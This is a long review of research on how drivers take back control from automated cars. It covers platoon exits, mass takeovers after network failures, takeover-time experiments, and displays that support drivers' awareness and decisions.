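Drivers took control after an average of 13.4 seconds in the slowest automated lane, 10.2 seconds in the middle one and 10.9 seconds in the fastest. (The abstract gives the 10.2-second figure for the fastest lane instead.) The drivers had a minute and no emergency, so these figures show that drivers use spare time when they have it, but not how quickly they can take over.

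Drivers then caused more trouble by staying in the automated lane while they slowed down enough to join the other traffic. They stayed there for an average of 8.6 seconds in the slowest lane and 15.2 seconds in the fastest. The automated car behind had to slow down too, which delayed it by 1.4 seconds in the slowest lane and 6.7 seconds in the fastest. Allowing for such delays, Bloomfield and colleagues estimated that the fastest lane could carry only 635 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,088 for the slowest. Letting people take over inside the string therefore removed much of the benefit of running it at high speed, even when nothing failed.

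There were six collisions in 360 trips. Bloomfield and colleagues attributed three to the exit manoeuvre, all in the group that had been travelling at 153 km/h. These drivers moved into the next lane too fast for the space available. In another 14 cases, a driver started to change lanes but gave up partway. This happened more often when the gaps in the string had been shortest. The researchers judged both rates unacceptably high.

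They attributed the other three collisions to the experiment itself and excluded them. One followed a fault in the simulator's graphics, and another probably happened because the car had no right-hand mirror. In the third, the driver did not respond to the message. When the experimenter pointed this out, the driver took control immediately, changed lanes at full speed and hit the car ahead. Excluding this trip makes sense in a study of planned exits, but of the 360 trips, it came closest to an urgent takeover.

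Speed may have been part of the problem. Drivers from the fastest lane were still averaging about 110 km/h when they left it, on a road with a limit of 88.5 km/h. The Federal Highway Administration, the US agency that sponsored the study, suggests a carry-over effect in its summary, in which people who have got used to the speed of the automated lane drive faster afterwards. The drivers may instead have had more speed to lose and seen a chance to move over before they finished slowing down.

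Carry-over also affects following distance. In *Carryover Effects of Highly Automated Convoy Driving on Subsequent Manual Driving Performance* (2014), Skottke, Debus and colleagues compared simulator drivers who had spent time in a closely spaced automated convoy with drivers who had driven manually throughout. After leaving the convoy, drivers kept shorter time gaps and varied more in their position within the lane. In any fallback that ends with a human driver, the car may therefore widen the gap to 35 metres and the driver may then close part of it, because that distance now seems long.

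Trials on public roads have used longer gaps and professional drivers. In the German project EDDI, MAN and the logistics company DB Schenker ran pairs of electronically linked trucks on the A9 motorway between Munich and Nuremberg in 2018 and 2019. The trucks kept 15 to 21 metres apart, a time gap of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h. The companies reported that over about 35,000 kilometres, drivers had to intervene only once every 2,000 kilometres. That is encouraging about the equipment, but fewer than 20 interventions by trained drivers who knew they were in a trial are little evidence of how a private motorist would cope.

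None of these studies cut the link between cars in a platoon and measured how drivers responded. Levitan and Bloomfield report that researchers used computer simulations to explore what role the driver might play if the Automated Highway System failed. The closest evidence about real people comes from experiments on urgent takeovers in single cars, with no other vehicles a few metres ahead and behind.

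### When every car needs a human at once

A network failure can affect every car in the area, whereas a broken radar normally affects only one. The cars that are closest together are likely to lose their data at the same time. Heavy traffic alone may cause such a failure. Le Lann considers a motorway with eight lanes and a vehicle every 11 metres, where about 880 vehicles would share the same radio channel. If each message is 6.8 kilobits and the channel carries 6 megabits a second, the channel is full when every vehicle sends about one message a second. In Segata and colleagues' simulations, the controllers sent ten messages a second.

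If all these cars then ask their drivers to take over, the chance that every driver does so safely is lower than the chance for a single driver. Suppose each driver has a 95 per cent chance of taking over safely in the time available. In an eight-car platoon with seven followers, the chance that all seven succeed is about 70 per cent, assuming that one driver's performance does not affect another's. That assumption fails in a platoon, because a driver who brakes too hard after looking up makes the takeover harder for the driver behind, who is also just looking up.

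Takeover experiments usually put one participant among simulated vehicles that behave predictably. Their results could therefore be too favourable for a network failure in which the drivers of surrounding cars also have to take over unexpectedly.

To limit the damage, Le Lann proposes that cars travel close together in groups of limited size, which he calls cohorts. The first car in a cohort would stay far enough back to stop in time even if the last car of the cohort ahead came to an instant halt. If the on-board systems of a whole cohort failed together, its cars might still hit one another, but the pile-up would not spread to the next cohort.

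Segata and colleagues call limiting the length of platoons "clearly undesirable", presumably because the spaces between groups take up road, but the loss of space is moderate. With cars 4.5 metres long travelling at 25 m/s with 5-metre gaps, an endless platoon takes up 9.5 metres of lane per car. If the leader of each eight-car group leaves about 65 metres, enough to react in half a second and brake to a stop at 6 m/s², the average rises to 17 metres per car. Human drivers keeping a two-second gap would take up 54.5 metres each. A road with capped groups would therefore still hold about three times as many cars as one with human drivers, and a total failure could wreck no more than eight cars in one chain.

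Another option is to spread the takeovers out. The European project TransAID, which ran from 2017 to 2020, studied places where many automated cars would reach their limits together, such as the approach to roadworks. In one of its measures, roadside infrastructure scheduled the takeover requests so that drivers did not all resume control at the same spot. This works for a limit known in advance. In a network failure, the cars may be unable to receive the schedule, so they would need a rule stored on board, such as widening the gaps from the back of the platoon forwards and asking each driver to take over only when their car has enough room.

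Someone also has to decide whether a particular human should take over. Le Lann points out that this may depend on how automated the surrounding vehicles are, which changes constantly and is hard for a car to find out. He cites a US Federal Aviation Administration finding that many aviation accidents and major incidents happen when pilots and technology fail together. A driver who has just lost the automation, in traffic that has lost it too, is in a similar position.

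During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many automated cars needed human help at once. A fire at an electrical substation had left about 130,000 customers without power and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the street, some at junctions, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but they sent so many requests in a short period that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

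The remote staff answer a car's questions but do not steer or brake, and the Level 4 taxis had nobody on board to take over, so the incident doesn't show how well people resume driving. It does show what happens when a single event causes hundreds of problems for a human backup that is adequate for scattered ones. Suppose ten staff members each need 30 seconds per request. They can handle 20 requests a minute, so if 100 cars call in the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes.

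Each Level 3 car has its own driver, so none would have to wait for a human to become available. But if a driver does not respond, the car may stop in its lane. One stationary car on a motorway is a hazard that other traffic can usually get around. After a network failure, there could be several in the same kilometre, and the people trying to steer around them might have taken the wheel only a few seconds earlier.

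## Simulator experiments on how long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers mostly in driving simulators, where a driver who reacts too late doesn't get hurt. In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits in a mock-up of a car and lets the automation drive while doing something else, such as a task on a tablet. After several minutes, an obstacle appears ahead and the car issues a takeover request. The experimenters choose how many seconds before the obstacle the request comes. This interval is the time budget, within which the driver has to react and complete the manoeuvre.

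The experimenters record when the driver looks at the road, touches the wheel and first steers or brakes, and then assess how well the driver took over.

Anyone who grabs a steering wheel turns it slightly, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a deliberate input. A common rule is that the wheel must turn more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal must move more than 10 per cent of its travel. Some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, chose to measure up to the deliberate input. They cite evidence that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between scenarios, probably because the movement is largely a reflex.

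### A budget of five seconds compared with seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, ran an early experiment of this kind at BMW. Thirty-two employees, aged about 28 on average, rode at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. At intervals they did a visual task on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them the system was flawless and they could ignore the road unless asked to take over.

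After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed a crash blocking the right-hand lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before the car would reach the crash. Drivers could stop or move into the middle lane, which was always empty. A second group drove the same route manually and met the same crash without a warning sound. The researchers left out four of the 32 drivers because eye tracking showed that the crash itself had caught their attention.

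| Average | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking input | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in the manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds started braking about one second later, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. With a five-second time budget, a driver who starts to brake after 2.06 seconds has 98 metres left and must brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. With a seven-second budget, a driver who starts after 3.10 seconds has 130 metres left and needs only 4.3 m/s².

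Peak acceleration here combines braking and swerving, and tyres on a dry road lose grip at around 10 m/s². The drivers who had been riding in the automated car came much closer to that limit than the manual drivers did, under both time budgets. The difference between the five-second and seven-second groups was smaller and not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 15 people in one group and 13 in the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people brake or swerve hard after a takeover than that two extra seconds prevent it.

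Three drivers in the five-second group were overwhelmed and either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most of the drivers who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder first. None of them hit anything because the middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to a crash in either group.

### Why a fast reaction can go with a poor takeover

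The five-second drivers reacted sooner than the seven-second drivers and generally drove worse, probably because a driver under pressure can turn the wheel before knowing where to steer. (How much of the scene drivers have grasped by then is a separate matter, which researchers test in other ways.)

*Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for the British driverless-car project Venturer, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover.

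Driving can stay unsteady long after the driver's first input. Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured this in a simulator at the University of Leeds for *Transition to manual* (2014). The figure of 35 to 40 seconds that Morgan and colleagues reported comes from this experiment. The analysis covered 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, on a simulated motorway with a 70 mph limit. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver steered and controlled the speed for a minute before the automation could come back on.

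For the first ten seconds after the switch-off, the cars hardly weaved and the drivers made few steering corrections. Merat and colleagues interpret this as a delay before drivers resumed control, not as good driving. The car had presumably just continued on the path the automation had set. Between 10 and 15 seconds, both weaving and corrections rose sharply, and they settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph a car covers about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

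Drivers steered more steadily and watched the road more consistently when the automation switched off on schedule than in the other drive, where it switched off when they were looking away. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, but the comparison cannot fully establish that, because some of the difference may come from inattention rather than surprise.

The 40 seconds in the Leeds result is a period in which the driver is already in charge but would probably cope badly with a second problem, such as the car ahead braking. It is not the time a person needs to avoid an obstacle, which Gold's drivers did in a few seconds, though not smoothly.

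### What traffic, tasks and warnings do to takeover time

Gold's drivers had an empty lane to escape into. Körber and colleagues (2016) tested how traffic in the neighbouring lanes affects takeovers, in an experiment whose takeover times Liang and colleagues tabulate. Seventy-two people, half of them young adults and half mostly in their sixties, rode at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. Three times in about 20 minutes, a stopped vehicle appeared in their lane, seven seconds ahead. The neighbouring lanes had 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre. To simulate a phone call, half the participants spent the drive playing a game in which they guessed animals by asking the experimenter yes-or-no questions.

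| Group | No traffic | 10 vehicles per km | 20 vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no task | 2.58 s | 3.32 s | 3.52 s |
| Young, talking | 2.76 s | 3.70 s | 3.66 s |
| Older, no task | 2.41 s | 3.41 s | 3.41 s |
| Older, talking | 2.62 s | 3.25 s | 3.56 s |

Traffic added about 0.6 to 1 second to takeover time in every group, and nearly all of the increase came with the first 10 vehicles per kilometre. Drivers in traffic also swerved harder and had more collisions. The conversation made no significant difference to takeover time, although it may have slightly reduced the safety margin.

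A platoon that has just opened its gaps would be in denser traffic than this. With cars 35 metres apart, the target distance for ACC at 100 km/h in the earlier examples, a single lane holds about 25 vehicles per kilometre. However, the effect of density is not settled. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* reports that heavier traffic significantly shortened takeover time, and suggests that differences in driving culture may explain the conflict with earlier results. Another possibility is that crowded traffic makes a request feel more urgent. The same experiment also showed that drivers who turned the wheel sharply or took it with one hand during the takeover could be badly placed if the airbag went off.

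The driver's other activity slows a takeover more when it demands thought. In *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, a Level 3 experiment, participants who had to summarize the news took longest to respond and to return their eyes to the road. City driving produced longer takeover times and higher workload than motorway driving. It also spread drivers' attention more widely, perhaps because there was more to look at.

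The form of the takeover request has a small but measurable effect on response time. Yoon and colleagues (2019; figures also in the review by Liang and colleagues) tested seven combinations of visual, sound and vibration signals. People watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal alone and 1.97 seconds when a sound came with it. Adding vibration to both only reduced the average to 1.95 seconds. With all seven combinations, people talking on the phone responded more slowly than people watching a video. The averages ranged from 1.88 to 2.56 seconds, a smaller spread than is typical between drivers who received the same signal.

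### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Of the 28 test conditions that Liang and colleagues list as examples, 26 were highly urgent. They class a takeover as highly urgent if the driver has eight seconds or less to take over, or is told to react as fast as possible. Drive Pilot's ten seconds would count as medium urgency, and a planned motorway exit with a minute's notice as low.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied everyday takeovers because other researchers had largely neglected them. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system while the car drove itself, then took over when it prompted them, with no collision imminent. Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, describes the prompt as an icon on the instrument cluster and a computer voice saying "please resume control".

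Drivers who did not have to take over urgently took substantially longer than drivers in urgent experiments, and longer still if they had been reading. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the medians differed by 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing. Drivers leaving Bloomfield's automated lanes had 60 seconds available and took 10 seconds or more. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the situation.

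An unhurried takeover also leaves time to prepare the driver. Lu and colleagues found that, as of 2016, attempts to split the handover into steps had not significantly improved driving. In the experiment reported in *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), however, takeover requests that arrived in several stages improved performance in scheduled takeovers, mostly for women and for drivers who waited until the final stage, the command to take over, before they responded.

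### Why the average is a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues (2019) carried out the largest of these comparisons, a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79. Since the longest time is a mean, some drivers presumably took longer than that.

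The range partly reflects differences in urgency and in what researchers asked participants to do. It also does not show how much individuals vary. Takeover times within an experiment are typically right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the fast end and a few taking far longer. The times cannot fall below zero, but they have no comparable upper limit.

An invented example shows what this does to a safety calculation. Suppose 100 drivers receive a takeover request 6 seconds before an obstacle, and another 100 receive it 10 seconds before. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone needs 2 seconds for the manoeuvre itself, so the latest safe first input comes after 4 seconds in one case and 8 in the other. **These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.**

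| Takeover time | Drivers with a 6-second budget | Drivers with a 10-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60 | 20 |
| 3 s | 25 | 35 |
| 4 s | 8 | 25 |
| 6 s | 4 | 16 |
| 10 s | 3 | 4 |
| **Mean takeover time** | **2.8 s** | **3.8 s** |
| **Drivers who act too late** | **7** | **4** |

With the 6-second budget, the mean of 2.8 seconds is below the 4-second limit, but 7 drivers in 100 act too late. If a designer added 2 seconds for the manoeuvre to the mean and set the budget at 4.8 seconds, 40 of the 100 drivers would miss the new deadline, assuming they behaved as before.

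With the longer time budget, drivers take a second longer on average to take over, but fewer of them fail. Mean takeover time alone would therefore make the longer warning look harmful.

The example also shows why a designer can't use takeover times measured under one budget to choose another. Drivers given 8 seconds will probably take longer than those given 6, and some who would have acted in time with 6 seconds may be too late with 8. So although 97 of the drivers with 6 seconds act within that time, a budget of 8 seconds may leave more than the other 3 too late.

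Experiments are poor at measuring the slowest drivers. If one driver in 20 is dangerously slow, there is about an even chance that a group of 13, the size of Gold's seven-second group, won't include any. Short time budgets also hide how slow a driver would have been. With a five-second budget, a driver who hasn't reacted in that time has already reached the obstacle. Very slow drivers may also be left out of the results. In the traffic-density experiment, a 79-year-old participant missed a request altogether, and the researchers excluded that person from the statistics on takeover performance. This is reasonable for comparing traffic densities, but someone setting a time budget would most want to know about that driver.

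### How long the budget should be

Warning drivers earlier gives them a longer time budget, which tends to produce steadier driving and fewer crashes. But Liang and colleagues conclude that the benefit follows an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time and get worse when it becomes needlessly long. The curve is qualitative, so it does not specify the best budget.

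One reason for the decline is that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts (2022), who warn that this is dangerous if the driver then decides not to respond. Early radio warnings of a crash the driver can't see yet carry the same risk, because the extra time helps only if the driver believes the warning.

Liang and colleagues propose that cars set the time budget separately for each takeover, by predicting how long the driver will need in that situation and adding a buffer. A driver who is watching the road might have a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds, and one who is absorbed in a report 6 seconds. With a 3-second buffer, the car would ask the first driver to take over 5 seconds ahead and the second 9 seconds ahead.

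A car cannot always warn the driver early enough. If its sensors detect a crash only five seconds away, predicting that the driver needs nine seconds doesn't provide the other four. But the car can act on the prediction before anything goes wrong. It could drive more slowly while the driver is absorbed, since halving the speed doubles the time it takes to cover a given sensor range, or it could prompt the driver to look up now and then. Both measures depend on predicting the slow responses, and a prediction that is right only on average would repeat the designer's mistake in the example above.

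### How much people differ

The evidence conflicts on whether age helps predict takeover time. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers. In another experiment summarized by Liang and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger ones. Li and colleagues used a less urgent scenario, so older drivers may be slower than younger ones only when they have time to spare.

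Other differences are harder for a car to detect. Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes a study by a team at the university, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, that compared ice hockey players who had a history of concussion or repeated blows to the head with people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports. During an hour in a simulated Level 3 car, the players took over successfully 81 per cent of the time and the comparison group 93 per cent. The players were also slower to take control and did worse on questions about the traffic afterwards. Yet they did no worse on cognitive tests and did not find the session more stressful, so neither a standard test nor the players themselves would necessarily have revealed the problem.

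Thompson (2026) reports in *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says* that each group had only 17 people. If everyone faced the same number of requests, two players who failed every time would account for the entire 12-percentage-point difference. The study is a reason to investigate head injuries further, but it is too small to show how much they matter.

The comparison group's result is arguably more worrying, because its members did not have the players' history of head impacts and still failed 7 per cent of the time. The earlier example of an eight-car platoon assumed that each driver had a 95 per cent chance of taking over safely. If each driver's chance is 93 per cent instead, the chance that all seven followers succeed falls from about 70 per cent to about 60 per cent.

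### What a simulator leaves out

Participants in a simulator know that a crash won't hurt them. Real danger might make them react faster, or it might make them freeze or wrench the wheel. The forces in a simulator are also artificial, and Gold and colleagues caution that their acceleration figures may differ from those on a real road.

Participants also have little time to get used to the automation. Gold's drivers met their critical takeover after a quarter of an hour, and the Binghamton session lasted an hour. Merat's drivers had more practice than most, having taken part in two earlier studies with the same simulator, and their behaviour still changed within a single drive. By the third time the automation switched off because they had looked away, about half had learned to keep it running by watching the road. Over a year, an owner whose car almost never hands back control would learn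 instead that they can look away.

The main limitation of takeover experiments is that participants expect a takeover. The researchers explain the request beforehand and usually let participants practise responding to it. In the traffic-density experiment, participants waited only about six minutes for the next request. If Merat and colleagues are right that drivers do better when they expect the automation to switch off, participants probably respond faster and more steadily in these experiments than they would on an ordinary commute. None of the experiments tested drivers who had, for example, read on the way to work every day for six months without a single request.

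## Experiments on what drivers understand when they take over

A driver can be steering within three seconds of a takeover request without knowing whether a car is alongside. To find out what a driver has understood, researchers have to question the driver, track the driver's eyes, or set up a danger that only someone who understood the scene would avoid.

### How much of the scene a driver takes in

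The simplest method is to test people without having them drive. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed people traffic videos of different lengths and tested what they had understood. Viewers don't have to put down a tablet or reach for the wheel, so the method separates the time people need to understand a scene from the time they need to move. The task is also easier than a real takeover because viewers have nothing else to do. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* uses video-clip data to check a model that predicts a driver's awareness from the time since the car handed back control. In this model, a driver who has just taken the wheel is still building up awareness.

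Drivers also have to anticipate dangers they cannot yet see. A latent hazard is a place from which danger could emerge, such as a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. In a simulator study announced in SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, Vlakveld and three colleagues measured how many latent hazards drivers looked at. Fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while the car drove itself. One group then had four seconds' notice before they had to drive, and the other had six. On average, the four-second group looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards and the six-second group at 47 per cent.

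Two more seconds made a large difference, but even the six-second group missed more than half of the hazards. At 100 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in six seconds. A glance at the van doesn't prove that the driver thought of a pedestrian, so these figures may overstate what people understood.

However, people who have been driving all along miss hazards too. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* therefore compared drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard with a group who drove manually throughout. It defined the minimum warning as the time drivers need to regain the awareness they would have had if they had been driving all along. This is a stricter standard than taking over promptly without crashing. Drivers in Vlakveld's study were more aware with six seconds than with four, so four seconds was too short for them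 to take in all they could. The study tested only two time budgets, so it cannot show when the improvement would have stopped.

### Seeing the road but misunderstanding the car

Suppose two drivers are approaching a stationary lorry. Anna has been reading and hasn't seen it, so she lacks awareness of the traffic. Ben has seen it but expects his car to brake, although only its lane keeping is switched on. His problem is mode confusion. A few more seconds to look at the road would help Anna, but Ben could spend them watching the lorry and still not brake, even though an eye tracker would record him as attentive.

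Drivers can make this mistake in either direction. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) cites an on-road study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which drivers kept their hands on the wheel at Level 3, where they didn't need to, or took them off at Level 2, where they shouldn't have. Keeping hands on the wheel unnecessarily makes the drive somewhat less comfortable, while taking them off at Level 2 can leave nobody ready to steer.

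A driver may also change the mode without noticing. Hopkins (2019) encountered this in *Human Automation Coordination*, a University of Toronto thesis, while preparing a simulator in which turning the wheel switched off lane keeping. When the threshold was below 5 degrees, people regularly switched it off by accident as they put their hands on the wheel. At 6 degrees or slightly more, they had trouble switching it off and often oversteered into the opposing lane. Hopkins settled on 5 degrees, though the right threshold would depend on the car.

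Platooning adds modes that can look identical from the driver's seat. In the SafeSwitch design, a car with one working link and a car with none both follow at 35 metres at 100 km/h, so the driver can't tell from the gap whether the car still receives data from the vehicle ahead. A driver who wrongly believes it does may expect the car to brake earlier than it now can.

### When the car has not detected the problem

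In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers would cope better if they could see what the car had detected and what it planned to do. In the study, 48 drivers used a simulated Level 2 car in a city. Some saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, some saw a green line marking its planned path for the next three to five seconds, and others saw both or neither. The images appeared over the view of the road, as they would on an augmented-reality display. Half the participants drove by day and half by night.

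Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, for example a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, for example a pedestrian behind a parked car. The only sign of the failure on the display was a missing box or a green line that ran into the hazard.

Drivers failed to take over in about 15 per cent of cases. The average lead time (the time left when the driver took control) was only 1.1 seconds. Lead time was about a second longer for visible hazards than for hidden ones, and 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day.

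Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver braked or steered within the event window. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so nobody had to avoid the hazard. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² without delay. At that speed, an average driver in this experiment might just have stopped in time, but many slower drivers would not have.

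None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The evidence in their favour is indirect. Drivers who saw boxes rated their own awareness 0.6 points higher than drivers without a display, on a scale where the average was 5.2, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by improving awareness. But participants gave the ratings after each event, and someone who has just reacted in time has reason to think that he or she was aware. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. (They also contradict themselves about the effect of darkness. Their results show lower awareness at night, while their discussion says it was higher.)

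Drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combination may have been too much to take in, though they did not ask drivers to rate their workload. Showing the path, with or without the boxes, increased trust in the automation, even though it failed in all six test events. This added trust could delay the takeover that the display is supposed to prompt.

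A missing box is also of limited help. A driver who notices that a pedestrian has no box has already seen the pedestrian, and learns only that the car probably won't brake. That could save a second of waiting to see whether it does. This helps a Level 2 driver, who must watch the road, but not a Level 3 driver who is reading.

### Warning the driver before the failure

If the car can detect a problem in advance, a designer can choose between a single takeover request and a display that tracks the problem as it develops. Hopkins compared the two in her main experiment with 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. They rode in a simulated Level 2 car behind another vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h), with a word-matching game on a tablet beside them. They believed that they would earn money for correct answers and lose some of it for poor driving.

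The lane keeping failed in two ways. In one, the car followed the edge line into a turning lane at a junction instead of going straight on. Drivers had learned about this limitation in training, so they could anticipate the failure if they saw the junction coming. In the other, the car suddenly veered right on a straight road, with nothing outside the car to warn the driver.

Nineteen drivers received a takeover request six seconds before the failure, with a picture of hands on a steering wheel and a loud beep. The other 17 had a seven-bar reliability display that was always visible. It fell to five bars 26 seconds before the failure and kept dropping. Six seconds before the failure, it turned orange and the same beep sounded. Both groups also drove without a display.

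| Percentage of drivers who acted before the failure | Junction: hands on wheel | Junction: took over | Straight road: hands on wheel | Straight road: took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request group, without display | 21 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Request group, with request | 95 | 37 | 100 | 41 |
| Reliability group, without display | 47 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability group, with display | 100 | 94 | 94 | 82 |

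When there was no display, the junction prompted some drivers to get ready. They put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds earlier on average than on the straight road, and used the tablet 36 per cent less in the 30 seconds before the failure. Most still waited for the car to go wrong before taking over. Hopkins suggests they felt able to wait because they knew from training that they would not crash.

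Nearly everyone had their hands on the wheel in time with either display, probably because both used the beep. The bars on the reliability display led far more drivers to take over before the failure. Compared with the request, this display brought takeovers forward by a further 1.8 seconds at the junction and 2.2 seconds on the straight road. Drivers in both groups also steered more smoothly with a display than without one.

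The extra information did not increase workload. Drivers' workload ratings fell by about 10 points with the request at the junction and by about 11 with the reliability display on the straight road, and did not change significantly in the other two comparisons. On the straight road, however, drivers used the tablet for the game less before a failure, by 26 per cent with the request and 40 per cent with the reliability display. This is a drawback in a car sold on the promise that its owner can do something else, but it may also be why the display worked.

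Hopkins herself says the comparison favors the display over the request. Whenever the bars fell, a failure followed, so the display was in effect a 26-second warning. In a real car, the bars would often drop and recover without a failure, and drivers might learn to ignore them. The experiment shows that a longer, perfectly accurate warning is better than a short one.

It also provides little evidence about true silent failures. Hopkins calls the swerve on the straight road "unpredictable", but it was unpredictable only to the driver. The car would have had to predict it 26 seconds ahead to lower the bars. In a true silent failure, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, the car would keep showing seven bars.

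### Helping the driver choose what to do

A driver with both hands on the wheel still has to decide whether to brake or change lanes. Eriksson tested four kinds of support for that decision in his Southampton thesis. Twenty-five drivers played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h towards a much slower vehicle. The seat vibrated to signal that they should take over twelve seconds before the car would hit the slower vehicle.

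A group of faster cars was approaching in the left lane. Sometimes they were 160 metres behind, which left room to change lanes. Sometimes they were only 50 metres behind and would arrive in 4.5 seconds, so the driver had to slow down and let them pass. Each driver experienced both situations with the vibration alone and with three images projected onto the road:

- a sphere that highlighted the slow vehicle
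- a green carpet on the left lane if it was clear, or a red barrier along the lane markings if it wasn't
- an arrow indicating whether to change lanes or brake

| Support | Waited when the lane was not clear | Changed lanes in time when it was clear | Braked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration only | 76% | 96% | 12% |
| With sphere | 76% | 85% | 32% |
| With carpet or barrier | 83% | 100% | 8% |
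| With arrow | 84% | 99% | 4% |

The sphere led to worse choices. Drivers could see that something was wrong ahead but not what to do about it, and many braked when they had room to overtake. The carpet and the arrow led to better choices. Drivers with the carpet also changed into a clear lane faster, in a median of 5.5 seconds compared with 7 seconds for vibration alone. No image made drivers look up, take the wheel, or begin to brake or steer any sooner, so the drivers with the carpet saved their time in deciding what to do.

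When the arrow indicated braking, drivers turned their heads towards the left lane less than they did with vibration alone. This was harmless here because the arrow was right, but Eriksson treats it as a sign of complacency. A driver who relies on an arrow instead of checking the lane has no protection if the arrow is wrong. Eriksson recommends the carpet and barrier because they mark where the driver needs to look.

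Workload again did not rise. On 21-step scales, the average rating was about 7.4 with vibration alone or the sphere and about 6.5 with the carpet or the arrow. (The thesis gives the carpet a total of 4.46, but its six component ratings average 6.5.) The overall difference was statistically significant, but no difference between two displays was. The sphere added one image, as the carpet did, but that image didn't show drivers what they needed to know. Its poor results therefore can't be explained simply by too much information.

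Together with Hopkins's results, this suggests that alerting the driver and explaining the situation call for different signals. A vibration or a beep can draw a driver's attention away from a tablet, but can't easily explain which lane is free. Images can show that once the driver is looking. Eriksson proposes alerting the driver with a vibration or sound, then explaining the situation with pictures or speech. Speech leaves the eyes free for the road, but saying "Car approaching on the left" takes about two seconds, nearly half of the 4.5 seconds before the faster cars arrive.

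Staged warnings can improve scheduled handovers, as the experiment on unhurried takeovers found, but drivers don't always treat an early stage as early.

### Experts who kept watching the road

Bazilinskyy and colleagues saw this when they studied eight professional driving assessors (people who train driving examiners) from CBR, the Dutch licensing authority. In November 2024, the researchers took them into real traffic jams in a Renault Espace and asked them to think aloud. Each assessor sat in the back, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen with live video of the road ahead. The car seemed to drive itself at up to 60 km/h, but a professional driver hidden in front controlled it throughout. To "take over", the assessor pressed two buttons on the dummy wheel.

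The assessors received 54 non-urgent requests, shown in orange, and 34 urgent ones, shown in red. They were told to respond immediately only to red, but they almost always pressed the buttons at once for either colour and worked out the reason during or after the takeover. One said that "you immediately start looking for" the cause. When assessors could not find one, they were surprised and confused.

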